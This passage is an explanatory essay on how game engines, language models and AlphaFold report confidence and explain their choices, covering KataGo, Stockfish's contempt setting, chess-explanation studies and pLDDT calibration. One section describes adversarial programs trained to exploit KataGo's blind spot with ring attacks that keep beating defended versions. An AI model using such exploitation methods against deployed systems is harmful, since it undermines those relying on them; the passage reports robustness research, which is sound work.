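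Go has no endgame tables, because the board fills up instead of emptying. Haque and colleagues instead used constructed endgames that split into independent regions, which a program can solve exactly. In 120 positions that White wins by half a point, the exact solver won every game as White against KataGo. When KataGo played White, using 100 simulations a move, it lost 11 of the 120 games.

In one Go puzzle, the only winning move is K1. KataGo's network gave K1 a probability of 10% and gave three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. After 200,000 simulations, KataGo was still switching between those three moves and estimated the chance of winning at 30–34%. With perfect play, the chance is 100%. But KataGo was not going to find K1, so it would probably have lost to a strong opponent. Its estimate was far too low for the position and, if anything, too high for KataGo's own chances.

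### Fortresses

A fortress is a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break, even with extra material. In a simple example, White has a king, a pawn on the leftmost file and a bishop that moves on dark squares, and Black has only a king, which stands in the corner where the pawn would become a queen. That corner is a light square, so the bishop can never attack it. If White takes away all the neighbouring squares, Black has no legal move but isn't in check, so the game is drawn by stalemate. White can't win despite being ahead by a bishop and a pawn, which is usually a winning advantage.

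Engines get this example right because the endgame tables cover it. They have more trouble with fortresses that involve too many pieces for any table. Suppose the pawns are locked across the whole board, neither king can get through, and White has an extra rook but no open file to use it on. Even if the engine searches thirty moves ahead, White still has the extra rook at the end of every line, so the score can stay at several pawns in White's favour for a very long time. It often falls only when the search goes deep enough to reach a draw under the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

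A person who knows about fortresses can tell that the score is misleading when it stops changing, since a winning side normally makes progress, but a single score doesn't show this. Stockfish's curve converts +2.00 to a 99.3% chance of winning. That figure can be correct on average across all positions scored +2.00 and still be wrong for every fortress among them.

The engine's moves inside the fortress may all be correct, since shuffling the rook back and forth keeps the draw. The misjudgement does harm earlier, when the engine gives up a real advantage for a position it wrongly evaluates as winning. Training on game outcomes tends to correct such errors, because self-play games that reach a fortress end in draws and the value output is trained to match those results. But if a type of fortress almost never appears in those games, training does little to correct the engine's evaluation of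 it.

### KataGo's confidence while it was losing

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat KataGo. It learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, whose network it could consult to predict replies, and its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations a move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million simulations a move. The program plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it easily. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large group of stones in a ring and then capturing the ring.

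For most of such a game, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. A 99% forecast that turns out wrong has a log loss of 4.6, compared with 0.69 for a 50% forecast. The attacking program's estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly.

KataGo chose its moves using the 99% estimate, so the estimate was honest in the sense of Friedl and colleagues, though not truthful. It may even have been a reasonable forecast for self-play, which is what KataGo's value output, like AlphaZero's, is trained to predict. A second KataGo playing as the opponent would have had the same blind spot and might never have gone after the ring. The estimate was misleading because the actual opponent was a different player.

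After the attack became public, KataGo's developers started some of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions where the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 simulations. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In one defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. For each defended version, an attacker trained against it learned to win.

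| Defended version of KataGo | Attack | Attacker's win rate | KataGo's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring attack | 65% | 4,096 |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | KataGo gives away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| May 2024, also trained on positions from both attacks above | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Final round's attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
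| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |

Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a different type of network, a vision transformer, to see whether the weakness came from KataGo's architecture. Ring attacks beat that program too. They suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that trains only against itself may never meet the positions that would expose its mistakes. The defences help somewhat, since attacks on later versions win less often at high search than the original attack did. But the same kind of attack, which an amateur can learn to avoid, kept working.

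### Contempt

The errors described so far come from things engines failed to learn. For several years, Stockfish also displayed a score that its developers had deliberately shifted, because the engine won more games with the shift.

Stockfish had a setting called contempt, which the developer Stéphane Nicolet set to 20 centipawns by default. In a note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326* (2018), he explained that it keeps the engine from simplifying too quickly when it is slightly behind. Suppose Stockfish evaluates its position at −0.10 and can force a draw by repeating moves. Without contempt, it takes the draw, which scores 0.00. With contempt, it adds 0.20 to its own side of the evaluation, so playing on scores +0.10 and it keeps going. According to BeyondCritics, in *To analysis.sesse.net owner : disable contempt*, Stockfish added the full amount to the middlegame part of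 the score and only half to the endgame part, which also made exchanging pieces look worse.

This helped against weaker opponents. Nicolet reported tests against Stockfish 7, which was about 130 rating points weaker. The gain grew from nothing at zero contempt to 30 rating points at a contempt of 40 centipawns. That would raise the stronger version's expected score from about 68% to about 72%.

The contempt shift made Stockfish's evaluations less accurate for people analysing games, who had no weaker opponent to beat. Birchfield (2021), in *Stockfish no longer has contempt*, complained that contempt inflated the score by 24 centipawns, including on websites where users couldn't change the setting. Another forum member replied that the websites could have set it to zero. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180418-1549* (2018) shows that the developers had added a separate contempt control for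 analysis in April 2018, with the options Both, Off, White and Black. jhellis3, in *New Stockfish contempt*, proposed the neater solution of letting the search use contempt and subtracting it before displaying the score.

The developers removed the contempt setting in June 2021, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058* (2021) documents, after failing to make it work with the neural network that Stockfish had begun to use for evaluation. Stockfish's displayed evaluations are now separate from its play, as jhellis3 wanted. The September 2026 update to the fitted curve changed the evaluations and percentages that users see but did not affect the moves.

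Contempt was easy to correct because people had added it by hand and knew its size. Leela's preference for safe moves came from training, and nobody knows how much to subtract for it. Sandmann and colleagues could weaken it only by adjusting the network's internals. With their adjustment, Leela solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had been getting right.

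## Attempts to make engines explain their moves

A chess engine doesn't output reasons for its moves, so researchers have tried to extract them from the engine or build something that supplies them. How well these attempts have worked depends on what one expects of an explanation.

An explanation of an engine's move is useful if reading it improves someone's play. It is true of the position if the feature it describes is on the board and makes the move good. It is faithful to the engine if that feature led the engine to choose the move. An explanation can have one of these properties without having all of them. A complete printout of the arithmetic in AlphaZero's network would be faithful, but nobody could use it. When Leela misses a winning sacrifice and plays a quiet move, a faithful explanation would include the excessive weight that its later layers give to the opponent's threats, which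 isn't a good reason for the move. A coach who explains an engine's move by telling a beginner that knights belong near the centre may improve the beginner's play even if the engine moved its knight for some other reason.

### A queen sacrifice

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) analyses an opening position in which White must choose a square for a bishop. The natural square is e3, and a grandmaster who saw the position chose it. AlphaZero plays the bishop to g5 instead. If Black attacks it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, the bishop goes back to e3. The position is then the same as if White had played to e3 at once, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

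In one line of AlphaZero's search, the success of a queen sacrifice depends on the pawn on h6. Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen takes the pawn that recaptured there. Black moves a knight from f6 to g4, opening an attack on the queen from the bishop behind it. Instead of moving the queen, White takes the knight with the h-pawn. Black takes the queen, and White's bishop recaptures. White has given up a queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, a loss of two points on the usual scale (nine for a queen, three for a knight or bishop, one for a pawn). Schut and colleagues still judge White to be better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable.

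A fluent commentator might instead say that the sacrifice works because White's bishop on d4 controls the long diagonal towards Black's king, the black bishop that guarded those squares is gone, and White's own pawn no longer blocks the h-file beside the king. All of this is correct, but it would also be correct if White had played the bishop straight to e3 and then made the same sacrifice. The two final positions differ only in whether the black pawn is on h6 or h7, and with the pawn on h7 White is losing. A player who learned the idea from this commentary would eventually sacrifice a queen in a position where the sacrifice loses.

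Mentioning the pawn on h6 would distinguish these two boards, but it would not fully explain the sacrifice either, since a pawn on h6 is usually no reason to give up a queen. A good explanation has to include the combination that makes the sacrifice work.

Even a complete explanation of that kind might not be faithful. The main line AlphaZero calculated after the bishop move to g5 contains no queen sacrifice. The grandmaster, after seeing AlphaZero's calculations, gave other reasons for the move: with the pawn on h6, Black's plan of advancing the f-pawn works less well, and White gains a target for a pawn attack. Both accounts may be true of the position. To learn which affected AlphaZero's choice, someone would have to alter the search, for example by deleting the branch with the sacrifice and checking whether g5 still ranked above e3.

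### Teaching grandmasters by example

Schut and colleagues wanted to find knowledge in AlphaZero that people lack. Probes like those of McGrath and colleagues look for concepts that people have already named, so Schut's team needed a method that starts from the engine's choices.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. For each position, the researchers compared the line that the search chose with lines it rejected, recording the numbers that one layer of the network computes along each. They then looked for a list of weights, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that gives a higher weighted sum along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. Suppose a layer had only four numbers, (2, 0, 5, 1) on the chosen line and (2, 3, 1, 1) on a rejected one. The weights (0, 0, 1, 0) give sums of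 5 and 1, so the third number alone distinguishes the lines, and the concept is whatever that number responds to. The real layer has thousands of numbers, and the weights have to work at every step of several lines.

Many concepts found this way fit only one position or restate something players already know, so the researchers filtered them. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right move in positions typical of a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on the others. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, which the network's activity during human games could account for about as well as its activity during AlphaZero's own games. About 17 concepts in every 1,000 passed both filters.

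Four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, then attempted puzzles built from the surviving concepts. Each first attempted one set, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report gains of 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points, which correspond to the following numbers of puzzles.

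| Grandmaster | Right before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Right on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, but the fourth by only one puzzle. The study had no comparison group that solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so the improvement may only mean that the second set was easier. The grandmasters may also have learned only that the answers tend to be odd-looking moves, and picked such moves. But a general preference for odd moves would not explain why some of the learning was uneven. One player found the right move for a concept about playing for space while behind in material. On a later puzzle for the same concept, he rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because he saw a reply that seemed to refute it.

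The study therefore gives some evidence that the concepts are useful. Whether they are true is harder to judge, because nobody put them into words. The grandmasters saw moves and worked out the idea for themselves, and nobody compared their ideas with the list of weights. The weights are closer to the engine's own reasons than anything else in this section, since they come from its network and its search. Schut and colleagues also showed that shifting the network's internal values in the direction given by a concept's weights can make AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme, so the network does use such directions. However, they ran this check on puzzles that people had already sorted by strategic theme, so it supports the method more than it supports the new concepts.

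### Scoring the stated reason

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, score explanations with a test that the commentary on the queen sacrifice would fail. They took 100 positions from master games in which one move keeps a modest advantage and a weaker move loses it. For each position, Stockfish generated boards that can arise after the good move with the advantage intact, and boards that can arise after the weaker move. It also generated "nearby negatives", boards reached by playing the good move but later making a mistake that loses the advantage. These look much like the boards where the advantage is kept.

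A language model is given four boards that follow the good move and four that follow the weaker one, but no nearby negatives. It has to write its explanation as a motif, a small program that returns true or false for any board. Press and Golubev then run the motif on eight unseen boards of each of the three kinds, and its score is its lowest accuracy on any one kind. If the commentary on the queen sacrifice were wrong about all the nearby negatives and right about all the other boards, it would score zero, although its average accuracy would be 67%.

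Leading language models did very badly when simply asked for an explanation. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1% on average and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 6.2%. One of Fable 5's motifs checked only that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. Another model, Opus 5, produced a motif that required each side to have a queen and at least one rook. Both motifs matched the boards shown, but they also matched every nearby negative.

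Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, has the model look for general ideas, or motifs, before it explains particular moves. The model proposes a motif, and the system tests it on 100,000 positions that Stockfish rates as good for the player to move and 100,000 that it rates as bad. "Ahead in material", for example, is true of 61.5% of the good positions and 5.5% of the bad ones. The system keeps a motif if it is true of the good positions at least one percentage point more often than of the bad ones and does not largely duplicate one already in the collection. To explain a move, the system picks motifs from this collection that also fit the eight boards on display. Scores rose for all eight models that Press and Golubev tested, reaching 29.6% for Fable 5 and 20.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. All eight also improved in Go and shogi, but Fable 5 got worse in draughts.

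The scores are better for comparing explanations with each other, and 29.6% is not the share of moves that the system explains correctly. A program that flipped a coin for every board would average about 35% under this rule, because its lowest accuracy on three sets of eight boards is usually a little below one half. A real motif gives similar answers on similar boards, so when it fails to capture the reason for a move, it tends to be wrong about nearly all the nearby negatives at once.

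Fifteen titled chess players compared explanations from the two methods and preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 judgments, though the margin of error includes an even split. When all the players who judged a pair agreed, they chose BinProp's explanation 74.6% of the time. These figures measure which explanations the players thought were better, not whether reading them improves anyone's play.

Press and Golubev say that they do not measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's reasoning. Their method uses Stockfish's moves and evaluations but does not examine how Stockfish produces them. A motif can therefore be true of the position, as far as Stockfish's evaluations are right, and have nothing to do with how Stockfish chose the move. The scores also rate the programs, not the sentences that a reader sees, which a separate step generates from each program.

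### Following a strategy in words

Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, said in a 2026 interview that players can still disagree with engines but have "lost the ability to explain why". *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes him and tests explanations by having players follow them.

For each puzzle, an engine worked out the player's best move at every turn, including answers to the opponent's three strongest replies. A language model put this tree of moves into words, and another player then tried to solve the puzzle using the description. At each of the opponent's turns, the test tried up to three replies and continued with the one the player handled worst. This exposed descriptions that covered only the expected line. The score was Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning from the final position.

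On chess puzzles, OpenAI's model o3 scored 0.62 on its own and 0.61 when it received only the puzzle's themes, such as "fork" or "king safety". The themes didn't help because knowing that a puzzle contains a fork doesn't tell a player which piece to move. The model scored 0.81 with a description it had written from the engine's moves and 0.85 with the raw tree of moves, compared with 0.88 for perfect play. Cui and colleagues conclude that putting a strategy into words helps but loses something. The loss was small, and o3 recovered it by revising its descriptions in response to criticism, which raised the score to 0.85.

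Thirty students also took part. Their average score was 0.44 without help, 0.53 with solutions from a chess book and 0.51 with o3's descriptions. When the test allowed only the opponent's best reply, they scored 0.60 with o3's descriptions and 0.57 with the book. The differences between the two kinds of description are small compared with the spread between students, but they fit a pattern in which the language model describes the main line well and the human author better prepares the reader for surprises.

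A description of a move can be useful even if it is false. In one puzzle, o3's description recommended capturing the "d-pawn" on d5 with the queen, although the piece there was a knight. The move was right, so a reader who followed the instructions would have played it. In another puzzle, Black could capture a rook with the king and stay far ahead. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrote its description three times in response to its own criticism. The final version recommended the capture, but gave a detailed and wrong account of the checks that would follow and concluded that Black was already lost.

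Cui and colleagues call a description faithful if a player can recover the engine's moves from it. This standard doesn't measure whether the description gives the engine's reasons. Their descriptions summarize what the engine would do, and any reasons they give come from the language model.

### Text and vectors

An engine's network computes far more than it outputs. Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, measured how much a language model loses when it receives only a written summary. They connected a language model with 14 billion parameters to a Leela network in two ways. One version could query Leela about a position and received a text listing Leela's top moves, with a probability and a value for each. The other, LLAMIA, received the same text plus 32 vectors (lists of numbers) that a small trained network computes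 from Leela's internal state. Their training was otherwise the same.

| Task | Text only | Text and vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting human players' moves, standard set | 45% | 53% |
| Predicting human players' moves, unusual conditions | 39% | 49% |
| Ranking puzzles by difficulty | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Ranking puzzles by how interesting players found them | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Notes on single moves, overlap with human notes | 33.2 | 45.8 |
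| Commentary on whole games, graded by a language model | 0.40 | 0.75 |

(The scores for ranking puzzles are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order as the human data and 0 means no relation.)

Harini and colleagues call the gap between the two versions "verbalization debt". The gap appeared in language models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and grew during training. They also checked that the extra vectors were not helping merely by giving the model more room to compute. When they filled the same 32 slots with vectors from a network that encodes only the board, the score was 0.29 for commentary and stayed at 0.08 for interesting puzzles.

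The LLAMIA paper also argues that text cannot faithfully carry what a chess network represents. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the text was a fixed summary of a few moves. A longer text, with the probabilities of every legal move or an account of the threats the network detects, might have closed part of the gap. LLAMIA's commentary is also text, and skilled players preferred it in 72.2% of 180 comparisons, by a wider margin for insight than for accuracy. So a model that has learned to read the network's vectors can put some of what the summary left out into words.

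The commentary is probably useful, though the players only rated it and did not have to play from it. The evidence that it is true of the position also comes from their ratings. The language model's access to the engine's internal state doesn't ensure that its words describe that state, though it might make this system seem the most faithful of these systems. During training, the reward for commentary was based on a language model's grades, so training pushed the system towards whatever that judge rated highly.

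### QUEEN

QUEEN is a language model that chooses its own moves and explains them. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, built it by adding layers that let a language model with about three billion parameters use the internal numbers of a Leela network. They first trained the added layers on questions whose answers a program can check, such as which pieces stand on a file or which captures are possible after a given sequence of moves. Then they trained the system on about 15,000 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, after removing those with illegal moves or mistakes. Each explanation included a best move, a predicted line, some prose, other promising moves and an evaluation.

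QUEEN's main training adapts AlphaZero's loop to verbal explanations. The model explains a position and names three promising moves, then explains the positions they lead to. A second language model merges the three later explanations into a new explanation of the first position. Stockfish compares the line predicted in the new explanation with the original line at the point where they diverge. If the new move is worse or illegal, the system discards the new explanation; otherwise, the model trains on it. Over seven rounds, QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the same website's scale.

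| System | Estimated rating | Puzzles with no mistake in the predicted line | Conceptual coherence, 1 to 5 | Fluency, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 68.8% | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 66.9% | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 65.1% | 3.61 | 4.99 |

Conceptual coherence measures whether an explanation uses ideas such as forks and pins correctly, describes the purpose of each move accurately and avoids making things up. QUEEN plays much better than GPT-5.6 Sol but does worse on this measure. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge and may have favoured its own explanations, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept the weakness and offer a reason for it. If a merged explanation describes a motif that isn't on the board, the error can pass into the next round of training. Stockfish rejects bad moves, but nothing checks the explanations, and the model is trained only to make them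 resemble earlier ones.

Bhaskar and colleagues worried that QUEEN might copy Leela's choice and make up an explanation for it. They tested this on 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, and found that QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them. In 14.7% of the positions, its move was not among Leela's top five. This is good evidence against copying, but it also means that QUEEN's explanations are not explanations of Leela's moves. A player who wants to know why Leela prefers a move will often get reasons for a different one.

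QUEEN's explanations might still accurately describe how QUEEN itself chooses moves. But in the example that Bhaskar and colleagues print, the best move comes first and the reasons follow. A language model writes one word after another, so the sentences after the move cannot have produced it. They may describe what the network computed before it wrote the move, or they may be the kind of sentences that usually follow such a move in the training examples. This could be tested in the way Jenner and colleagues tested Leela's look-ahead. If QUEEN's stated reason for giving up a pawn is that Black's king is exposed, a researcher could replace the internal numbers that encode the exposed king with those from a similar board where the king is safe. If QUEEN still gave up the pawn, the stated reason would not be what led to the move.

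### Knowledge without a short statement

All of these attempts assume that a move has a reason short enough to state. The queen sacrifice may have one, since a person can name the pawn and follow the attack. Other advantages might be more like the weighted sum of 20,000 features mentioned in the 2021 debate about Go programs.

Most possible patterns have no short description. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10¹²⁰ strings of 30 words, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, ways to sort 1,000 chess positions into good and bad, so nearly all of these sortings match no 30-word statement. An engine's knowledge may still have a short description, because the rules of chess are short and determine which positions are good. "Follow every possible continuation to the end of the game" is in a sense a complete explanation of every move, but nobody can carry it out. People want a statement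 that is both short and usable at the board, and no counting argument can settle whether one exists.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In Cui and colleagues' puzzles, verbal descriptions compressed the engine's strategy well. In one puzzle, including five of the opponent's replies instead of one increased the engine's tree from 3 moves to 11 but only about doubled the length of the description. However, puzzles are a favourable case, because each has a sequence of moves that is clearly better than the rest.

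BinProp's motifs, which also cover quieter positions, are sometimes very long. One of Fable 5's requires equal material, no pieces in danger and a calm position around the player's own king. It also requires at least one of several advantages, including control of an open file, an enemy knight stranded at the edge of the board and much healthier pawns. Such a motif lists possible reasons instead of giving one. The length didn't clearly help. Fable 5 combined several ideas in 19 of its 20 motifs and scored 29.6%, while Opus 5, whose motifs mostly state a single idea, scored 29.1%. Press and Golubev also calculated that the average would rise to 66% if someone who knew the answers picked the best of all eight models' chosen motifs for each position. Choosing from so many attempts after seeing the answers inflates the figure, but there may still be better motifs than any one model picks.

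Knowledge that nobody can state may still be teachable. In Schut and colleagues' study, an earlier version of AlphaZero learned a concept from a small set of examples, without any statement of it. Learning it through self-play would have taken tens of thousands of steps. If the grandmasters' gains are real, people can learn some of this knowledge the same way. Like the wine-taster, they would be able to recognise the right move without being able to say what they recognised.

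An engine may prefer a move because of a great many tiny advantages, which is awkward for a system that has to give reasons. An honest explanation would say that there is no short reason, and perhaps give the expected line of play. All the explanations QUEEN trained on gave reasons in prose, so it had little opportunity to learn to answer that way.

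## AlphaFold's confidence scores as a report on its own accuracy

AlphaFold outputs a protein structure together with several estimates of how accurate it is, whereas a chess engine evaluates a position without estimating how far to trust the evaluation. The best known of AlphaFold's estimates, pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test), gives each residue, or amino acid in the chain, a number from 0 to 100. This number predicts the score the residue would get on lDDT, a test that compares a predicted structure with a measured one.

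### The grade

One way to compare two protein structures is to lay one over the other and measure the gaps between matching atoms. If AlphaFold predicts two rigid parts of a protein correctly but gets the angle between them slightly wrong, lining up one part leaves the other far out of place, so the measured error is large.

lDDT avoids the problem by comparing distances within each structure. As *AlphaFold model quality self‐assessment improvement via deep graph learning* explains, the calculation for one residue starts from its alpha carbon, a carbon atom in the protein's backbone, and takes every other alpha carbon within 15 ångströms of it in the measured structure. For each of these neighbours, it compares the measured distance with the distance in the prediction. The grade is

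lDDT = 100 × (f₀.₅ + f₁ + f₂ + f₄) / 4,

where f₀.₅ is the fraction of neighbours whose predicted distance is off by less than 0.5 ångströms, and f₁, f₂ and f₄ are the fractions off by less than 1, 2 and 4 ångströms.

Suppose a residue has 20 neighbours. The prediction gets 8 of the distances right to within 0.5 ångströms, 14 to within 1, 18 to within 2 and all 20 to within 4. These fractions are 40%, 70%, 90% and 100%, which average to a grade of 75. A neighbour that is actually 10.0 ångströms away but 10.7 in the prediction passes three of the four thresholds.

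Different errors can produce the same score. If all 20 distances were off by between 0.6 and 0.9 ångströms, the fractions would be 0%, 100%, 100% and 100%, which also average 75. That residue would have small errors everywhere, whereas the first had two neighbours misplaced by more than 2 ångströms. Errors below 0.5 ångströms do not lower the score. A perfect mirror image of the protein would score 100, because reflection leaves every distance unchanged, so AlphaFold relies on the main part of its loss to rule out mirror images.

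AlphaFold's 2021 version gives confidence scores only for alpha carbons, while AlphaFold 3, its 2024 successor, gives them for all atoms, according to the review *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution*.

### How AlphaFold predicts the grade

When someone uses AlphaFold on a new protein, there is no measured structure to compare the prediction with, so a small separate network estimates its accuracy. For each residue, this network takes the numbers that the main network has computed (384 of them, according to *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*) and outputs a probability for each of 50 ranges of lDDT, from 0–2 up to 98–100. The published pLDDT is the average of the ranges' midpoints, weighted by these probabilities.

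During training, AlphaFold predicts a structure, and the training program compares it with the measured structure to compute each residue's actual lDDT. The program then scores the small network's 50 probabilities against that value with log loss. Because log loss is strictly proper, overstating confidence increases the network's loss on average.

AlphaFold forecasts the quality of its own structures, so a system like it could make forecasting easier by producing structures that are reliably bad. The rest of AlphaFold's loss penalises bad structures, which discourages this. *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) removes the incentive by training the folding network first, freezing its parameters, and only then training a module to predict lDDT, also with 50 ranges and log loss.

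Reducing the 50 probabilities to a single average loses information, as AlphaZero's value output also does. A pLDDT of 75 could mean that the grade will almost certainly be about 75, or that it is equally likely to be 95 or 55.

### Errors between distant parts

Since pLDDT covers only local distances, a protein can score above 90 throughout even when its two halves are wrongly oriented relative to each other. AlphaFold's predicted aligned error covers this relative placement. For every pair of residues i and j, it estimates how far, in ångströms, residue j would be from its measured position if the predicted and measured structures were aligned on residue i alone. If the values are about 2 within each half of a protein and about 20 between the halves, the shape of each half is probably right, but their arrangement is close to a guess.

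Two summary scores condense these pairwise errors into a number between 0 and 1. The first, pTM, covers a whole structure. The second, ipTM, covers how separate protein chains fit together in a complex, and biologists use it to decide whether two proteins really bind in the way AlphaFold predicts. Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, write it as

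ipTM = the largest value, over all residues i, of the average over j of 1 / (1 + (PAEᵢⱼ / d₀)²),

where j runs over the residues in the other chains, PAEᵢⱼ is the predicted aligned error and d₀ is a distance that depends on the chains' length. With d₀ at 5 ångströms, a predicted error of 2.5 contributes 0.8, an error of 5 contributes 0.5 and an error of 10 contributes 0.2. If half the residues in the other chain have an error of 2.5 and half have 10, the average is 0.5.

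### Why pLDDT counts as a report

pLDDT meets the conditions for an honest report better than anything a chess engine outputs. The proposition is fixed: if someone measured this protein, the prediction would earn about this grade at this residue. AlphaFold has an estimate of it and a channel for stating it. Biologists can check the answer whenever a laboratory measures the structure, and no rater's opinion enters the training. Nor has anyone shifted the number afterwards to serve some other purpose, as Stockfish's developers did with contempt. The estimate also does some work, because AlphaFold makes five predictions for each protein and uses the confidence score to choose between them.

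What training cannot guarantee is that the link between estimate and output holds on new proteins, when there is no longer any loss to pay. DeepMind tested this on structures that laboratories had released after AlphaFold's training data ended. Across 10,795 protein chains, Jumper and colleagues found that the best-fitting line between the two was

actual lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17,

so chains that AlphaFold rated at 80 earned about 78.6 on average. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, repeated the test on 2.76 million individual residues. On their line, residues rated at 90 earned about 88.9 on average, and residues rated at 50 earned about 50.3.

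These averages are very good, but the correlation between predicted and measured accuracy for individual residues was 0.73. The score therefore accounts for only about half of the variation in accuracy between residues (0.73² ≈ 0.53). The test proteins also came from the Protein Data Bank, which contains only proteins whose structures researchers have been able to measure.

Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues give two cut-offs that biologists now use widely. When a residue scores above 70, its backbone is generally correct. Above 90, its side chain, the part that differs between amino acids, is usually correct too, and the first angle along the side chain was right about 80% of the time. In their predictions for nearly all human proteins, 58% of residues scored above 70 and 36% above 90. AlphaFold thus reported low confidence in the remaining 42%.

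### Confident errors

Measuring how often AlphaFold gives high scores to wrong structures requires a standard more accurate than the predictions. Most tests use the atomic models in the Protein Data Bank, but people built those models, and some are poor in places. Some researchers have argued that where AlphaFold's prediction differs from one of those models, the prediction might be right.

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold's predictions with the experimental evidence used to build published models. X-ray crystallography produces a map of where the electrons in a crystal are, and a researcher then fits atoms into the map. The team used 102 good maps that they had computed without using any published model. They had started from AlphaFold's predictions when computing the maps, so any bias should favour AlphaFold.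 The average correlation between prediction and map was still only 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the published models.

They also superimposed the predictions on the published models, compared the positions of the alpha carbons, and sorted the errors by pLDDT.

| pLDDT | Median error | Residues off by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
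| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

For comparison, alpha carbons in two crystals of the same protein, packed in different ways, differed by a median of 0.3 ångströms.

The table shows that pLDDT ranks residues sensibly, but also that one residue in ten at the highest confidence level is more than 2 ångströms from its published position, which is more than the width of a carbon atom. This isn't the rate at which the score is wrong, because Terwilliger and colleagues measured these errors by superimposing whole structures. A correctly predicted part that has swung out of place therefore counts as wrong, although pLDDT doesn't measure how parts are placed relative to each other. When they bent each prediction smoothly towards the published model, the average correlation with the maps rose from 0.56 to 0.67, about a third of the way to the published models' correlation. For atoms 4 to 8 ångströms apart,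 distances in the moderately to highly confident parts of the predictions were off by a median of about 0.1 ångströms, about the same as the difference between two crystals of one protein. For atoms about 50 ångströms apart, the predictions were off by 0.7 ångströms, while the crystals differed by 0.4.

Some of the errors were local, though. In one structure, the predicted backbone of six consecutive residues ran outside the map, while the published model fitted it closely. All six had scores above 90, which are supposed to indicate that such errors are unlikely. In another structure, the prediction also missed the map, but the map was blurred there, probably because the chain takes up several positions in the crystal, and AlphaFold may have predicted one of the rarer ones.

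Errors in side chains were more common. Among residues with scores of at least 70, 20% of AlphaFold's side chains differed clearly from the published model, and about a third of those, or 7% of the total, were incompatible with the maps. Between pairs of crystals the figures were 6% and 2%. Since the 2021 version's pLDDT grades only alpha carbons, a misplaced side chain does not make a high score false. It can still make the prediction useless to a chemist, because side chains form most of the surface that a drug touches. Terwilliger and colleagues also checked 733 residues that the original papers on these proteins had discussed by name, and AlphaFold's side chain was incompatible with the maps for 53 of them, again 7%.

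AlphaFold's predictions are still often accurate. Computing a map from crystal data often requires a good initial guess at the structure. The review *AlphaFold two years on* describes a test by Terwilliger's team on 215 structures that had needed extra experiments, probably because no good guess was available. AlphaFold's predictions were close enough to serve as the guess for 208 of them.

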